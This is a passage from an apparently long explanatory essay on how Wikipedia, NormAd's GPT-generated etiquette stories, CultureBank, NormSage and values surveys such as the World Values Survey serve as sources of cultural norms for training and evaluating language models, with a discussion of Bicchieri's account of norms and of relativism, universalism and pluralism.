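| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

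Extra training on cultural samples barely improved scores on the cultural tests and made the model worse at mathematics. Adding tags appeared to help much more, but the gain on NormAd depended on how the model answered. When Sahu and colleagues had the models reason step by step first, the one trained with tags scored 64.7 per cent and the one trained without them scored 68.6. The tags may therefore have helped the model give a quick answer in the right form without teaching it more about etiquette. The tags also recorded subject, task, place and language, so the gain may not have come from the cultural tag. Each result comes from a single run.

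The experiment doesn't settle whether training on Wikipedia works, because the cultural samples were ordinary chatbot requests that happened to mention culture. They were also all translated from English, so a request in Amharic could still be about Thanksgiving. A good article about Ethiopian family life would contain far more relevant information. The experiment does suggest that giving a model more of whatever cultural material developers already have won't help much. The profiles in CultureAtlas are similar to the tags that helped on NormAd, so they would be natural to test next.

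### Who writes the articles

The value of further training also depends on who wrote the text. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites the latest survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In that survey, 80 per cent of editors identified as men, 14 per cent as women and 5 per cent as gender diverse, and respondents could choose more than one category. An article on marriage customs may therefore reflect mainly what men found worth including, although editors of any gender can draw on the same books. In 2024, about 20 per cent of the biographies in English Wikipedia were of women.

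Editors are also concentrated in rich countries. Catalan News' *Gender bias and Eurocentrism* cites a 2018 study that placed about 80 per cent of them in the Global North. Such figures are rough because registered editors seldom reveal where they live. According to *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012), researchers could get exact locations only for contributions made without an account, which were about 5 to 10 per cent of the total. The paper estimated that North Americans did about half of the editing on English Wikipedia. In mainland China, the government blocks Wikipedia, so people there need a workaround to edit the article on their own culture.

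Outsiders write much of what Wikipedia has on some places. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) cites a finding that a little over a quarter of edits to English articles about places came from within 100 kilometres. That figure undercounts locals, since someone in Amman who edits the page on Aqaba lives further away than that but is still Jordanian. The paper also cites a more telling finding, that articles about poorer countries and countries with weaker publishing industries have fewer local editors and cite fewer local sources. The study itself found that rural places have less local content than cities, even per inhabitant.

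Recruiting more local editors would only partly solve this problem, because Wikipedia requires them to rely on published sources. Johnson and Lescak point out that where a language has few accessible sources, an article may reflect an outside viewpoint. Suppose a Jordanian village has its own way of settling a quarrel between a father and son, and the only published account is by a foreign anthropologist. A villager writing about the custom on Wikipedia would have to cite the anthropologist.

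### Which places get more text

The best recent figures come from Wikidata, a database also run by the Wikimedia Foundation. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that English is listed as a language for 29.8 per cent of the people in it and Czech for 7.4 per cent, but Hindi for only 0.17 per cent and Swahili for 0.06 per cent. Hindi has more than thirty times as many native speakers as Czech. Uneven record-keeping probably explains part of the difference, since many entries are incomplete. Places show a similar pattern. For an earlier benchmark, Naous and other colleagues extracted 11,436 Western locations from Wikidata but only 1,061 Arab ones.

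The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition can overstate how much it would teach a model about a culture. In 2017 Dutch Wikipedia had 1.9 million articles, Hindi Wikipedia 122,000 and Bengali Wikipedia 51,000, according to *Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (Lemmerich, Sáez-Trumper and colleagues, 2018). But programs called bots generated a large share of the Dutch articles from databases. These articles mostly fill in a template with facts such as a town's population and its neighbours, so they would teach a model little about Dutch culture.

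CultureAtlas shows how coverage bias carries over into training data. Fung and colleagues counted the pages with statements about particular regions of each country. The United States had 1,452 and India 847, but Jordan had only 15, and Albania, Haiti and Kuwait had none. Some of these gaps come from the method, because Iceland also had none and Wikipedia has plenty about Iceland. Whatever the cause, a model trained on CultureAtlas would get a great deal of text about differences between American states and almost none about how Amman differs from a village in southern Jordan.

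### How language editions differ

Wikipedia has more than 300 separately written language editions. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), each has its own community of editors, which decides how to cover a topic and interprets the shared neutrality policy in its own way. Coverage differs even on harmless subjects. In *What is Trending on Wikipedia?*, Miz, Hanna and colleagues (2020) noticed that the Spanish article on cats had much more about diseases than the English one.

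Wikipedia's language editions also favour subjects from their own speakers' cultures. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) reviews research on this bias, including a 2018 study of 40 editions by Miquel-Ribé and Laniado, which found that most knowledge about a culture does not spread to other languages. It also cites a 2025 finding that the other editions use millions of sources that English Wikipedia does not. A developer who downloads only English articles therefore misses much of what people have written about their own cultures.

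But local knowledge can come with local bias. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) describes a study in which Oeberst and colleagues compared articles about 35 conflicts between groups. Each language edition presented its own side as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the opponent. The paper also describes how a small group of administrators gained control of Croatian Wikipedia and promoted a nationalist version of history. Serbian Wikipedia did not have comparable distortions, although the language is very similar, and power there was spread among more people. Both examples concern politics and history, and articles about table manners are probably less partisan.

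A Wikipedia edition does not always correspond to a single culture either. Editors from many countries write Arabic Wikipedia, whereas most editors of Japanese Wikipedia are from one country. Sahu and colleagues tagged a pretraining corpus drawn from the wider web. Of its Arabic cultural samples with an identifiable location, 19 per cent were about Egypt and 11 per cent about Saudi Arabia, and Jordan was not among the top five countries. A developer who uses Arabic text to represent Jordan would mostly be teaching the model about other countries.

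Combining Wikipedia editions can reduce the bias of any one of them. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, repeating each question in the languages of the countries claiming the territory. Without Wikipedia passages, the model Command-R gave matching answers across languages 64 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent with passages in the language of the question, and to 79 per cent with passages in several relevant languages. However, passages in one language lowered the figure for GPT-4o mini from 79 to 72 per cent.

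The models in this test received the passages with the question, so training on the same text might have a different effect. Answers can also be consistent but wrong. Still, the result supports Fung and colleagues' decision to use articles in each culture's main language as well as English. Adding those articles helps least for cultures that few people have written about in any language.

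## Annotated norm descriptions

Encyclopedia articles about national cultures devote little space to how people should behave, so researchers have built separate collections of norms. Each entry is a short rule of conduct, annotated with details such as the country it comes from or an example of someone breaking it. Adilazuarda and colleagues compared one of these collections, NormAd, with survey answers and Wikipedia. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues created NormAd to test language models, not to train them (*NORMAD*, 2025). They started from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that explains other cultures to Australians.

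### Who wrote the profiles

The Cultural Atlas dates from 2016. According to its *About* page, its makers are the public broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and Multicultural NSW, a state government agency. They want to improve relations between Australians and migrants, so each profile describes the society a first-generation migrant is likely to know. The page lists a research team of two.

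The profiles go through a more formal review than a typical Wikipedia article. According to the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* page, researchers begin with published sources, interview people from the culture and revise the text. Community members, academics and other outside experts then review it, and SBS gives final approval. Readers can send corrections after publication.

But most of the people consulted live in Australia, according to the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*. Someone who left Egypt 30 years ago may describe manners that young people in Cairo have since dropped. If most Australians from a country belong to a religion that is a minority there, the country's profile may also give that religion extra attention.

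The profiles also have a practical purpose that limits what they cover. According to SBS's *The Cultural Atlas*, they include things to do and avoid in "initial dealings with people from the culture". Such advice helps a visitor who needs to know how to greet a host and which flowers to bring, but not the woman in Amman who is deciding whether to take a job abroad, because she already knows the etiquette of her own culture.

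The Cultural Atlas team asks readers not to use the profiles to form expectations about individuals based on where they come from. Developers come close to doing this when they train a model on a country's norms to suit users from that country.

### From a profile to a labelled story

For each country and topic, Rao and colleagues gave the Atlas's norms to GPT-4 Turbo and asked for nine stories. A character follows a norm in three stories and breaks one in another three, and the last three are unrelated to the norm supplied.

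One story was based on the notes on eating in India, which explain that people consider the left hand unclean because they generally wash themselves with it. The model turned this into three pieces of text. The *rule of thumb* was that it is correct to eat with the right hand or with both hands. The *value*, meant to generalize the rule, was respect for "personal hygiene and intercultural boundaries". In the *story*, Lisa reaches for a cookie with her left hand, and the reader has to decide whether this is acceptable.

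The researchers chose the label "no" first and then told the model to write a story to fit it, so the label does not record a reader's judgment of the story.

NormAd's instructions also required the model to leave out nationality, place and religion, which is why a story about an Indian custom features Lisa and a cookie. The model had to choose conduct that is appropriate in the country but inappropriate in other cultures, so NormAd probably overrepresents differences between cultures relative to the manners they share. It also had to avoid actions that involve discrimination or inequality, even where these are deeply rooted. A model trained on the stories may therefore learn little about expectations that apply only to women, although a user may have to live with them.

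GPT-4 then checked whether each story was relevant to its rule, and the researchers regenerated the ones that failed. After three rounds they had 2,726 stories. GPT-4 also checked that each rule followed from the Atlas's notes (or, for the irrelevant stories, that it didn't) and that each value was a broader version of its rule. These checks removed 93 stories and left 2,633. Two Indian graduate students repeated these last checks on 144 samples and nearly always agreed with GPT-4.

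Finally, Rao and colleagues recruited workers from the United States, Mexico and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers examined each of 300 sampled stories, about one in nine of the dataset. A majority agreed with the label for 87 per cent of the stories, agreed that the rule came from the Atlas for 86 per cent, and found the value relevant to the Atlas's notes for only 76 per cent. If the sample is typical, a majority of raters would dispute about 340 labels in the whole dataset.

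These workers compared the stories with the Atlas's text. They weren't asked to judge whether people in India would mind about Lisa's cookie, and for most of the 75 countries, no one from the country took part in the checks. Each story has a single label, so the dataset doesn't record disagreement.

People wrote the Atlas's notes, such as the one about younger Egyptians deferring to older ones, and a language model wrote every value, rule and story. A developer who trains on the stories is therefore using inferences GPT-4 Turbo generated from the notes, rather than the edited human text of the notes themselves.

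### What the model sees

Rao and colleagues test a model on each story three times, with a different amount of help each time. For the story about Lisa, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the model sees with the story | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | India | That many Indians object to eating with the left hand |
| Country and value | India; respect for personal hygiene and intercultural boundaries | That hygiene here concerns which hand she uses |
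| Rule | Eat with the right hand or with both hands together | That using only the left hand breaks the rule |

The model must answer "yes", "no" or "neither", and the right answer here is "no" at every level. The level that states the rule requires no knowledge of India, so it mostly tests reading.

### Scores in 2024 and now

The models Rao and colleagues tested in 2024 are long out of date. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two recent commercial models and five small open ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two commercial models, two of the best models from 2024, and people.

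| | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 56 | 59 | 82 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 51 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 56 | 63 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 65 | 72 | 93 |
| Human raters | not tested | 92 | 96 |

The comparison across years is approximate because Singh and colleagues used a corrected release, in which the NormAd team had rewritten 219 of the 2,615 stories.

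The human scores are less reliable than they look. Two Indian graduate students labelled 480 stories with the rule in view. For the middle level, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, so the 92 per cent is based on only 36 stories. Agreement among the students was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha that averaged 0.45 and was only 0.24 for India, both well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

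Rao and colleagues attributed the low country-level scores to a failure to adapt to other cultures. They also noticed that models tended to approve of whatever the characters did. With only a country name, the five best models of 2024 correctly judged an average of about 75 per cent of the acceptable actions, 43 per cent of the unacceptable ones and 26 per cent of the neutral ones.

Models seem to have made little progress on these figures in two years, but Singh and colleagues traced most of the remaining errors to the neutral stories, which have a design flaw. Rao and colleagues based each neutral story on a norm from a different part of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their history and their answers to the World Values Survey. NormAd therefore depends partly on the survey too. The right answer for these stories is "neither" because the supplied norm doesn't apply to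 them.

In one example, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is about dressing neatly, so "neither" makes sense when the prompt includes the rule. At the country level, the prompt gives only the story and the word "Peru", and a sensible person without the rule would say whether Maria behaved well. The country name doesn't help either, because the NormAd team wrote the story for Austria and attached Peru in passing.

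Neutral stories make up about 30 per cent of the dataset, so a model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 65 per cent is close to that limit. At the country level, it judged none of the neutral stories correctly but got about 94 per cent of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Luna got 1 per cent of the neutral stories and about 80 per cent of the rest right.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by asking two separate questions: whether a norm bears on the action, and whether the action conforms to it. They scored the answers with Youden's J, which is

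J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model identifies and specificity is the share of negative cases. Guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. With the rule in view, Gemini scored 0.81 on whether the norm applied and about 0.97 on whether the action conformed. With only the country, it scored 0.15 and 0.88.

Training on the stories with country names but without the rules would teach a model to answer "neither" when a story shows ordinary good manners. NormAd would also add little to a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has already learned most of the etiquette in it. The remaining gaps vary by model. Given only the country as context for 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, Gemini wrongly accepted one and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 19.

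Other collections of norms are harder than NormAd. On *CultureForest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 92 per cent on the easy items but only 52 per cent on the medium ones and 56 per cent on the hard ones. High scores on NormAd therefore don't mean that recent models have mastered social norms in general.

### Which countries and groups are missing

NormAd covers the 75 countries that had suitable profiles in the Cultural Atlas. The Atlas team writes profiles in order of the size of each migrant population in Australia, starting from the 2016 census, although a community can speed up its own profile by helping. NormAd includes Malta but omits well over 100 other countries. A country of any size is more likely to be missing if few of its emigrants went to Australia.

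This coverage bias differs from Wikipedia's. NormAd has stories from Saudi Arabia, which wave 7 of the World Values Survey did not cover. Just over half of the 2,633 original stories come from two groups of countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the African-Islamic group and West and South Asia, while English-speaking countries supply only 209. Countries average about 35 stories each, and the quota of nine per topic does not depend on population, so NormAd avoids the huge gap between the United States and Jordan in CultureAtlas. However, a country as large and varied as India gets about as much coverage as a small island.

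Coverage within each country is thin. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant culture. Its profiles mention minorities, but the team considers a separate profile for every minority beyond its scope. NormAd then reduces each profile to single rules and has no field for the region, religion or generation that follows them. *ScopeBench* (2026) was designed to test the separate problem of how widely a norm applies.

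### Norms from social media: CultureBank

Social media comments can describe customs that are too recent or too minor for a reference work, and can include more than one opinion about them. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. They used one program to pick out the comments about culture and a language model to extract who does what, where and with whom. They then grouped similar descriptions, dropped groups with fewer than five descriptions, and had another model summarise each group in one entry. After removing offensive content, they had about 12,000 entries from TikTok. They made another 11,000 from Reddit in much the same way.

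The speakers are people who chose to comment in English. Some belong to the culture and others are tourists or migrants, but the entries have no field that records which. One entry describes Americans in France who are confused by electricity bills and driving habits, which is evidence about Americans as much as about France.

Unlike NormAd, CultureBank records disagreement. A model gives each comment a 1 if it supports the description and a 0 if it doesn't, and the average becomes the entry's agreement score. The claim that Australians don't expect tips scored 0.5, and the claim that Norwegians save sweets for Saturdays scored 0.8.

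These scores don't estimate how many Australians or Norwegians agree, because the commenters are not a random sample and are often few. In the test set, 924 of 1,169 entries were based on 20 comments or fewer. With the minimum of five, a score of 0.8 means that four people agreed and one didn't.

The instructions to the models cause further problems. The scoring model was told to judge whether a comment treated the behaviour as a norm or a taboo, which is different from whether people behave that way. A commenter could believe that a habit is both common and rude. The model that wrote the summaries was told to keep only the dominant opinion where comments conflicted, so a developer can see that half the comments about tipping in Australia disagreed, but not what those comments said.

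Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. One entry with a perfect score states that Americans took the word "chickpeas" from Spanish, but the Spanish word is "garbanzo". Four people checked a sample of 200 entries and traced 93 per cent of those from TikTok to other information online, but this shows only that someone else has made a similar claim.

Shi and colleagues also point out that people tend to post about a culture when something has surprised them. Ordinary behaviour gets less attention, so a model trained on the comments could learn to exaggerate cultural differences. NormAd has a similar bias, which its researchers introduced deliberately.

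Even so, training on CultureBank brought two older models slightly closer to survey results. On a test that includes World Values Survey questions, the similarity between the model's answers and those of real populations (100 is a perfect match) rose from 79.5 to 81.8 for Mixtral and from 83.6 to 85.4 for a small Llama 2 model. A second training method raised Mixtral's score by only one point and made it worse at a separate test of American and Indian norms. These small gains suggest that descriptions of everyday behaviour contain some of the same information as surveys of values.

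### Norms from conversations: NormSage

People rarely state the norms they live by, but they follow and break them when they talk. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung and colleagues (2022) tried to recover these norms from dialogue by splitting transcripts into five-line pieces and asking GPT-3 which norms each piece involved.

In one scene from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family, Mr Khan learns that someone else has booked the venue he wants. He talks over the man in charge and demands to see the manager, who turns out to be the same man. GPT-3 generated the norm that one should listen to others and let them speak from this scene. It then classified the norm as correct or incorrect, and the scene as following the norm, breaking it or being unrelated to it. It classified Mr Khan's behaviour as breaking the norm.

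Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos make up about 80 per cent of the text, and most of these are real people talking. The rest is mainly television, where the speakers are characters and the views may be those of the scriptwriters. The norm that Indians always offer guests food and drink comes from *Outsourced*, a comedy about an American salesman in India, of which the researchers had only 123 lines of dialogue. The norm that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day comes from *Citizen Khan*. A comedy writer might include either custom because it is typical or because it is funny.

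GPT-3 also added knowledge that wasn't in the dialogues, since five lines rarely show what a culture expects. Most of the norms it produced were general advice, like the rule about listening, and only 1,250 of more than 20,500 were specific to a culture.

NormSage gives each norm a score for GPT-3's confidence in its own answer, but doesn't record disagreement among people. The researchers discarded norms that scored below 0.7. GPT-3 correctly classified 81 per cent of 100 norms that people had already labelled as good or bad. A model one-sixteenth its size did as well or slightly better, and Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 was biased towards accepting text it had written.

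Fung and colleagues also asked raters who knew both cultures to match pairs of contrasting norms to the right cultures, with the cultures' names hidden. The raters were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Fung and colleagues consider this promising, but people can recognise a stereotype just as easily as an accurate description. The highest score, 91 per cent, was for telling "Western" norms from "Muslim" ones in *Citizen Khan*.

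## Whether written descriptions are more objective than survey answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues doubted that self-reported values were enough to teach a model about behaviour, so they added Wikipedia and NormAd, which they described as a "more objective, context-rich source" of norms, institutions and everyday practices. If people's stated attitudes are a poor guide to their conduct, that counts against surveys, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia or NormAd's invented stories about etiquette are a better guide.

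They don't define "objective", and their experiment measured how well the trained models performed, not whether the texts were accurate. They also acknowledge that Wikipedia has editorial biases and that NormAd's curated examples may not cover all the variation within a culture. CultureLLM had already claimed nearly the opposite, that survey answers are more objective than collections of norms. Both claims could be right, because "objective" has several meanings.

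### Four meanings of "objective"

NormAd's source material includes a note that younger Egyptians generally defer to older ones. Someone might call this note objective because it describes a shared practice rather than one person's opinion, or because its wording takes no side on whether the young ought to defer. They might also mean that a reader can check it against evidence, or that it fairly represents Egyptians, including 20-year-olds and people in small villages.

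A source can have one of these qualities without the others. A hostile traveller can describe a real practice in insulting words, and a neutrally worded sentence can be false. A survey can represent a population well and still record only private opinions. Adilazuarda and colleagues were troubled by this last possibility, but whether it is a serious fault depends on what a norm is.

### Norms as expectations

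The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed an influential account of this. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by three conditions:

- *Empirical expectations*: people believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: people believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't.
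- *Conditional preference*: people prefer to follow the rule if they hold both of these beliefs.

The last condition separates social norms from moral ones. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues to a club, but "the other soldiers did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. Conventions need only empirical expectations. If everyone in a country greets strangers with a bow, a visitor has good reason to bow even if nobody would disapprove of a handshake. Social norms usually require something people might prefer not to do, such as giving way to a father who is wrong. NormAd does not distinguish conventions from social norms, so a clumsy greeting and an insult to one's father can both be labeled "no".

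None of the three conditions requires people to like the rule. Bicchieri distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes others think, and predicts that the second will guide behaviour when the two conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites some evidence for this from a 1969 study of racial discrimination, in which people's behaviour was influenced mainly by what they believed society expected, not what they personally thought right.

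A norm can therefore survive even if most people dislike it. Each person sees the others complying, assumes they approve, and keeps quiet. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. In a small example from 1972, all the landlords a researcher interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were.

This part of the theory supports Adilazuarda and colleagues. If a survey asks only for people's own views, developers could average the answers perfectly and still miss the norm. But the theory also undermines the idea that norms exist independently of people's beliefs, for an observer to write down. Bicchieri imagines the last person on Earth coming across a broken chair. The chair still exists, but the norms no longer do, because they consisted of people's beliefs about one another.

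Observers can also miss a norm if they only watch behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik of Uganda, in which hunters went out alone during a famine so that nobody could expect them to share their catch. An observer would have seen no sharing, yet the hunters' efforts to avoid it make sense only if they still felt the norm. Later researchers disputed much of Turnbull's account, and the same problem can arise with any people whom outsiders know mainly through one book.

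If norms consist of expectations, the most direct way to find out about them is to ask people what they expect. A survey on whether women should work outside the home could include all of these questions:

| What the question measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Personal view | Should women be allowed to work outside the home? |
| Empirical expectation | How many of your neighbours' wives do so? |
| Normative expectation | How many of your neighbours think women should be allowed to? |
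| Conditional preference | Would you act differently if you learned that most of them approve? |

The World Values Survey questions in CultureLLM's list are mostly of the first kind, though some are about what happens in the respondent's neighbourhood. The fault Adilazuarda and colleagues identified therefore lies in the choice of questions, not in surveys as such.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

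Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked the first and third of these questions in Saudi Arabia and tested the fourth by experiment. In October 2017 they brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

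Of the men, 87 per cent agreed with the statement, but on average they guessed that 63 per cent did, and 72 per cent guessed too low. In a national online sample of about 1,500 men of the same ages, 82 per cent agreed and 92 per cent guessed too low.

The men might have told the researchers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a *list experiment* with half of the national sample. Some men saw a list of policy positions, others saw the same list plus the statement about women's work, and each man said only how many positions he supported. Nobody had to reveal his view on any single item, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who supported the added statement. That share was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

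The researchers then told a random half of the Riyadh men how their group had really answered. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. In the group without the information, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of the men who had received it. Most of the change came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the men reported what their wives had done since:

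| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife works outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either by phone from home or face to face in a shopping mall for 20 per cent more pay. Only 18 per cent chose the mall, but telling women about the national result raised that share by 15 percentage points.

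A developer teaching a model about Saudi Arabia in 2018 would have got a different answer from each source. The men's own views showed strong support for women working, and their guesses about other men's views showed weaker support. A description of practice would have recorded that only 4 per cent of the men in the national sample had a wife working outside the home. All three are accurate about different things, but it would be a mistake to infer from the 4 per cent figure that Saudi men disapproved of women working.

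Writers of norm descriptions can easily make that mistake. An informant who says "people here wouldn't accept it" is reporting a normative expectation, which is good evidence of the norm but may be wrong about what people think. A model that repeated the remark to a Saudi husband would reinforce the belief that Bursztyn and colleagues corrected. Such descriptions also go out of date. Saudi women's labour force participation has roughly doubled since the study.

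The average guess in Riyadh was that a majority of other men were in favour, although the study is sometimes taken to show that Saudi men wrongly believed most others were opposed. The men who had not seen the results put support below half, at 44 per cent, only when the researchers later asked about neighbours in general. Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is also different from wanting one's own wife to work, and most of the men preferred the gift card. The Riyadh men were young and had at least some college education, but 74 per cent of men over 35 also approved in a national survey from 2010–2011.

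A later survey of men and women at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. People can misjudge their neighbours' views on one question and not on a closely related one, so a developer can't use a standard correction to turn survey answers into norms.

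### Neutral wording

Wikipedia has the strongest claim to neutral wording. Under its *neutral point of view* policy, editors must represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion and without taking sides. They must attribute opinions to whoever holds them rather than state them as facts. One related policy requires that readers be able to check content against published sources, and another forbids *original research*, meaning claims that no published source has made.

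Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not to how many people hold them, so a neutral article may not reflect what people in a country believe. Suppose that most published books on a country describe strict obedience to fathers, while most people under 30 there reject it. An article that follows the policy would still give most of its space to obedience.

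The policy can't guarantee that different language editions agree either. In their study of territorial disputes, Li and colleagues expected the shared standard to limit cultural bias. But editors write each edition independently, so Li and colleagues labelled the viewpoint of each passage. They first had people label several hundred passages in five languages, then had GPT-4o label the whole set. GPT-4o's labels largely matched people's on whether a passage discussed the dispute at all, but not on which side it favoured. Li and colleagues concluded that judging viewpoint is itself subjective when the wording is subtle. Even people who read an article closely will therefore find it hard to establish that it is neutral.

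The policy still seems to do some good. Li and colleagues scored how much the language of a question changed a model's answer about which country a territory belonged to. Command-R scored 28.7 without Wikipedia passages, 12.2 with passages in the question's language, and 5.9 with passages in several relevant languages. If each edition simply reflected its own readers' side, passages in the question's language should have made the bias worse.

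NormAd's wording is less careful. The Cultural Atlas attributes the Indian rule about the left hand to the people who hold it, but GPT-4 Turbo's version states what is correct without attributing it to anyone, and the label on each story is also a judgment.

Survey questions can also bias answers. Many WVS items are one-sided statements, such as the claim that men make better political leaders than women, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. However, every respondent in a country hears much the same wording, and anyone can look it up.

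### Checking and representation

A reader can look through a Wikipedia article's history to see who changed what, and follow a footnote to check whether the article matches its source. Neither shows whether the source is right about the people it describes. With NormAd, a reader can compare a rule with the Cultural Atlas's notes, as the Mechanical Turk workers did, but can't repeat the interviews behind the notes.

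Another team can recalculate a survey's results from the published records or ask the same questions again. Bursztyn and colleagues did something similar when they compared their figure with the older national survey, in which 79 per cent of men under 36 approved of women's work. Nobody can check whether a particular respondent was sincere, but list experiments can reveal insincerity across a whole sample.

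Despite their gaps, surveys also represent a population better than the other two sources, because researchers choose respondents by a known procedure. Wikipedia's editors are self-selected, and the Cultural Atlas relies largely on people who have moved to Australia. This matters even for norms, because although an expert can explain what a rule means, finding out how many people expect others to follow it requires a sample.

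Some critics think all three sources record the wrong thing. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to treating culture as a store of facts and survey items. They draw on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of *thick description*, which he illustrated with a wink and a twitch. The two movements are physically identical, but the people involved understand one as a message and the other as an accident. On this view, even a perfect record of Egyptians rising for their elders would not show whether they did it from affection, fear or habit.

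Orlowski and colleagues also argue that no model can represent a culture completely, just as no flat map can show the globe without distortion. They want developers to pick a narrow context and have people from diverse cultural backgrounds judge the model's replies. This approach would suit a chatbot for hospital patients in Singapore better than one for the whole world. One drawback is that a thick description depends heavily on the person interpreting the scene, and two anthropologists may disagree about a wink with no agreed way to settle it. The paper includes no experiment, so it is unclear whether the approach produces better replies.

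### From what people expect to what a model should advise

Even if people in Jordan expect a young woman to get her parents' consent before she moves abroad, it does not follow that she should, or that a chatbot should tell her to. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that people ought to do what their culture expects, and no survey or encyclopedia can supply it. Bicchieri observes that people easily go from believing that something is usual to believing that it is right, and come to feel entitled to one another's compliance.

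Bicchieri's most extreme example is honour killing. In some communities, relatives expect a man to kill a sister who they believe has disgraced the family, and they shun him if he refuses. Bicchieri argues that even those who follow the norm might be better off if everyone abandoned it. A model should never advise anyone to follow this norm, but it should be able to explain it to a social worker or to a woman in danger. An accurate description helps the model explain the norm without endorsing it.

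*Relativists* would supply the missing premise. They hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a framework, such as a culture's. The American Anthropological Association made a similar argument in 1947, when it warned the United Nations commission drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights against basing it only on Western values. The same worry applies to a company in California whose chatbot gives family advice in Jordan.

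Disagreement within cultures is a problem for relativists. If a culture's norms decide what is right, everyone who tries to reform them is wrong by definition. In the Saudi study, what men approved of differed from what they thought others approved of, so it isn't clear what following the culture would mean. A relativist can reply that the framework consists of what people would endorse after reflection, but then norm descriptions are the wrong evidence, since they record what people expect now.

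*Universalists* think that some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever the local norms. Their advice can still vary from place to place, because local customs determine what a general principle requires. For example, "Don't insult your host" is a reason to eat with the right hand in Delhi but not in Toronto. The problem is deciding which principles are universal. People in powerful countries have often mistaken their own customs for universal standards, and a model that already leans towards Western values could make the same mistake.

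*Pluralists* such as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believe that there are several genuine values, that these can conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. Independence and loyalty to one's parents are both worth having, so the woman in Amman could choose either without making a moral mistake. Berlin denied that this was relativism, because people can understand and criticise the values of other cultures, and some conduct cannot be defended. Pluralism suits a model that sets out the reasonable options. It is less helpful if she asks which one to choose, and it still needs a way to decide which options are unreasonable.

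For most of the etiquette in NormAd, the three positions lead to the same advice, such as telling a visitor to India to use the right hand. They lead to different advice about family, sex, religion and punishment, where unattributed judgments do the most harm. Developers can reduce the problem by restoring the attribution that GPT-4 Turbo dropped. A model trained on "many people in India consider the left hand unclean" learns what people believe and can use that in advice without adopting the belief.

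### Adapting, impersonating and predicting

Models already respond differently depending on whether a prompt asks them to describe a group or to speak as one of its members. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models that newer versions have since replaced. They covered 13 countries in seven languages and tried four kinds of prompt. One contained only the question, in the local language. The others began with one of these sentences:

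- "I am from Jordan." (adapting to a user)
- "Answer as if you are from Jordan." (playing a persona)
- "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" (predicting a population)

Wedgwood and colleagues scored how far each prompt moved a model towards the answers people had really given. If B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R its answer to the new prompt and H the spread of human answers, the score is

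d(B, H) − d(R, H),

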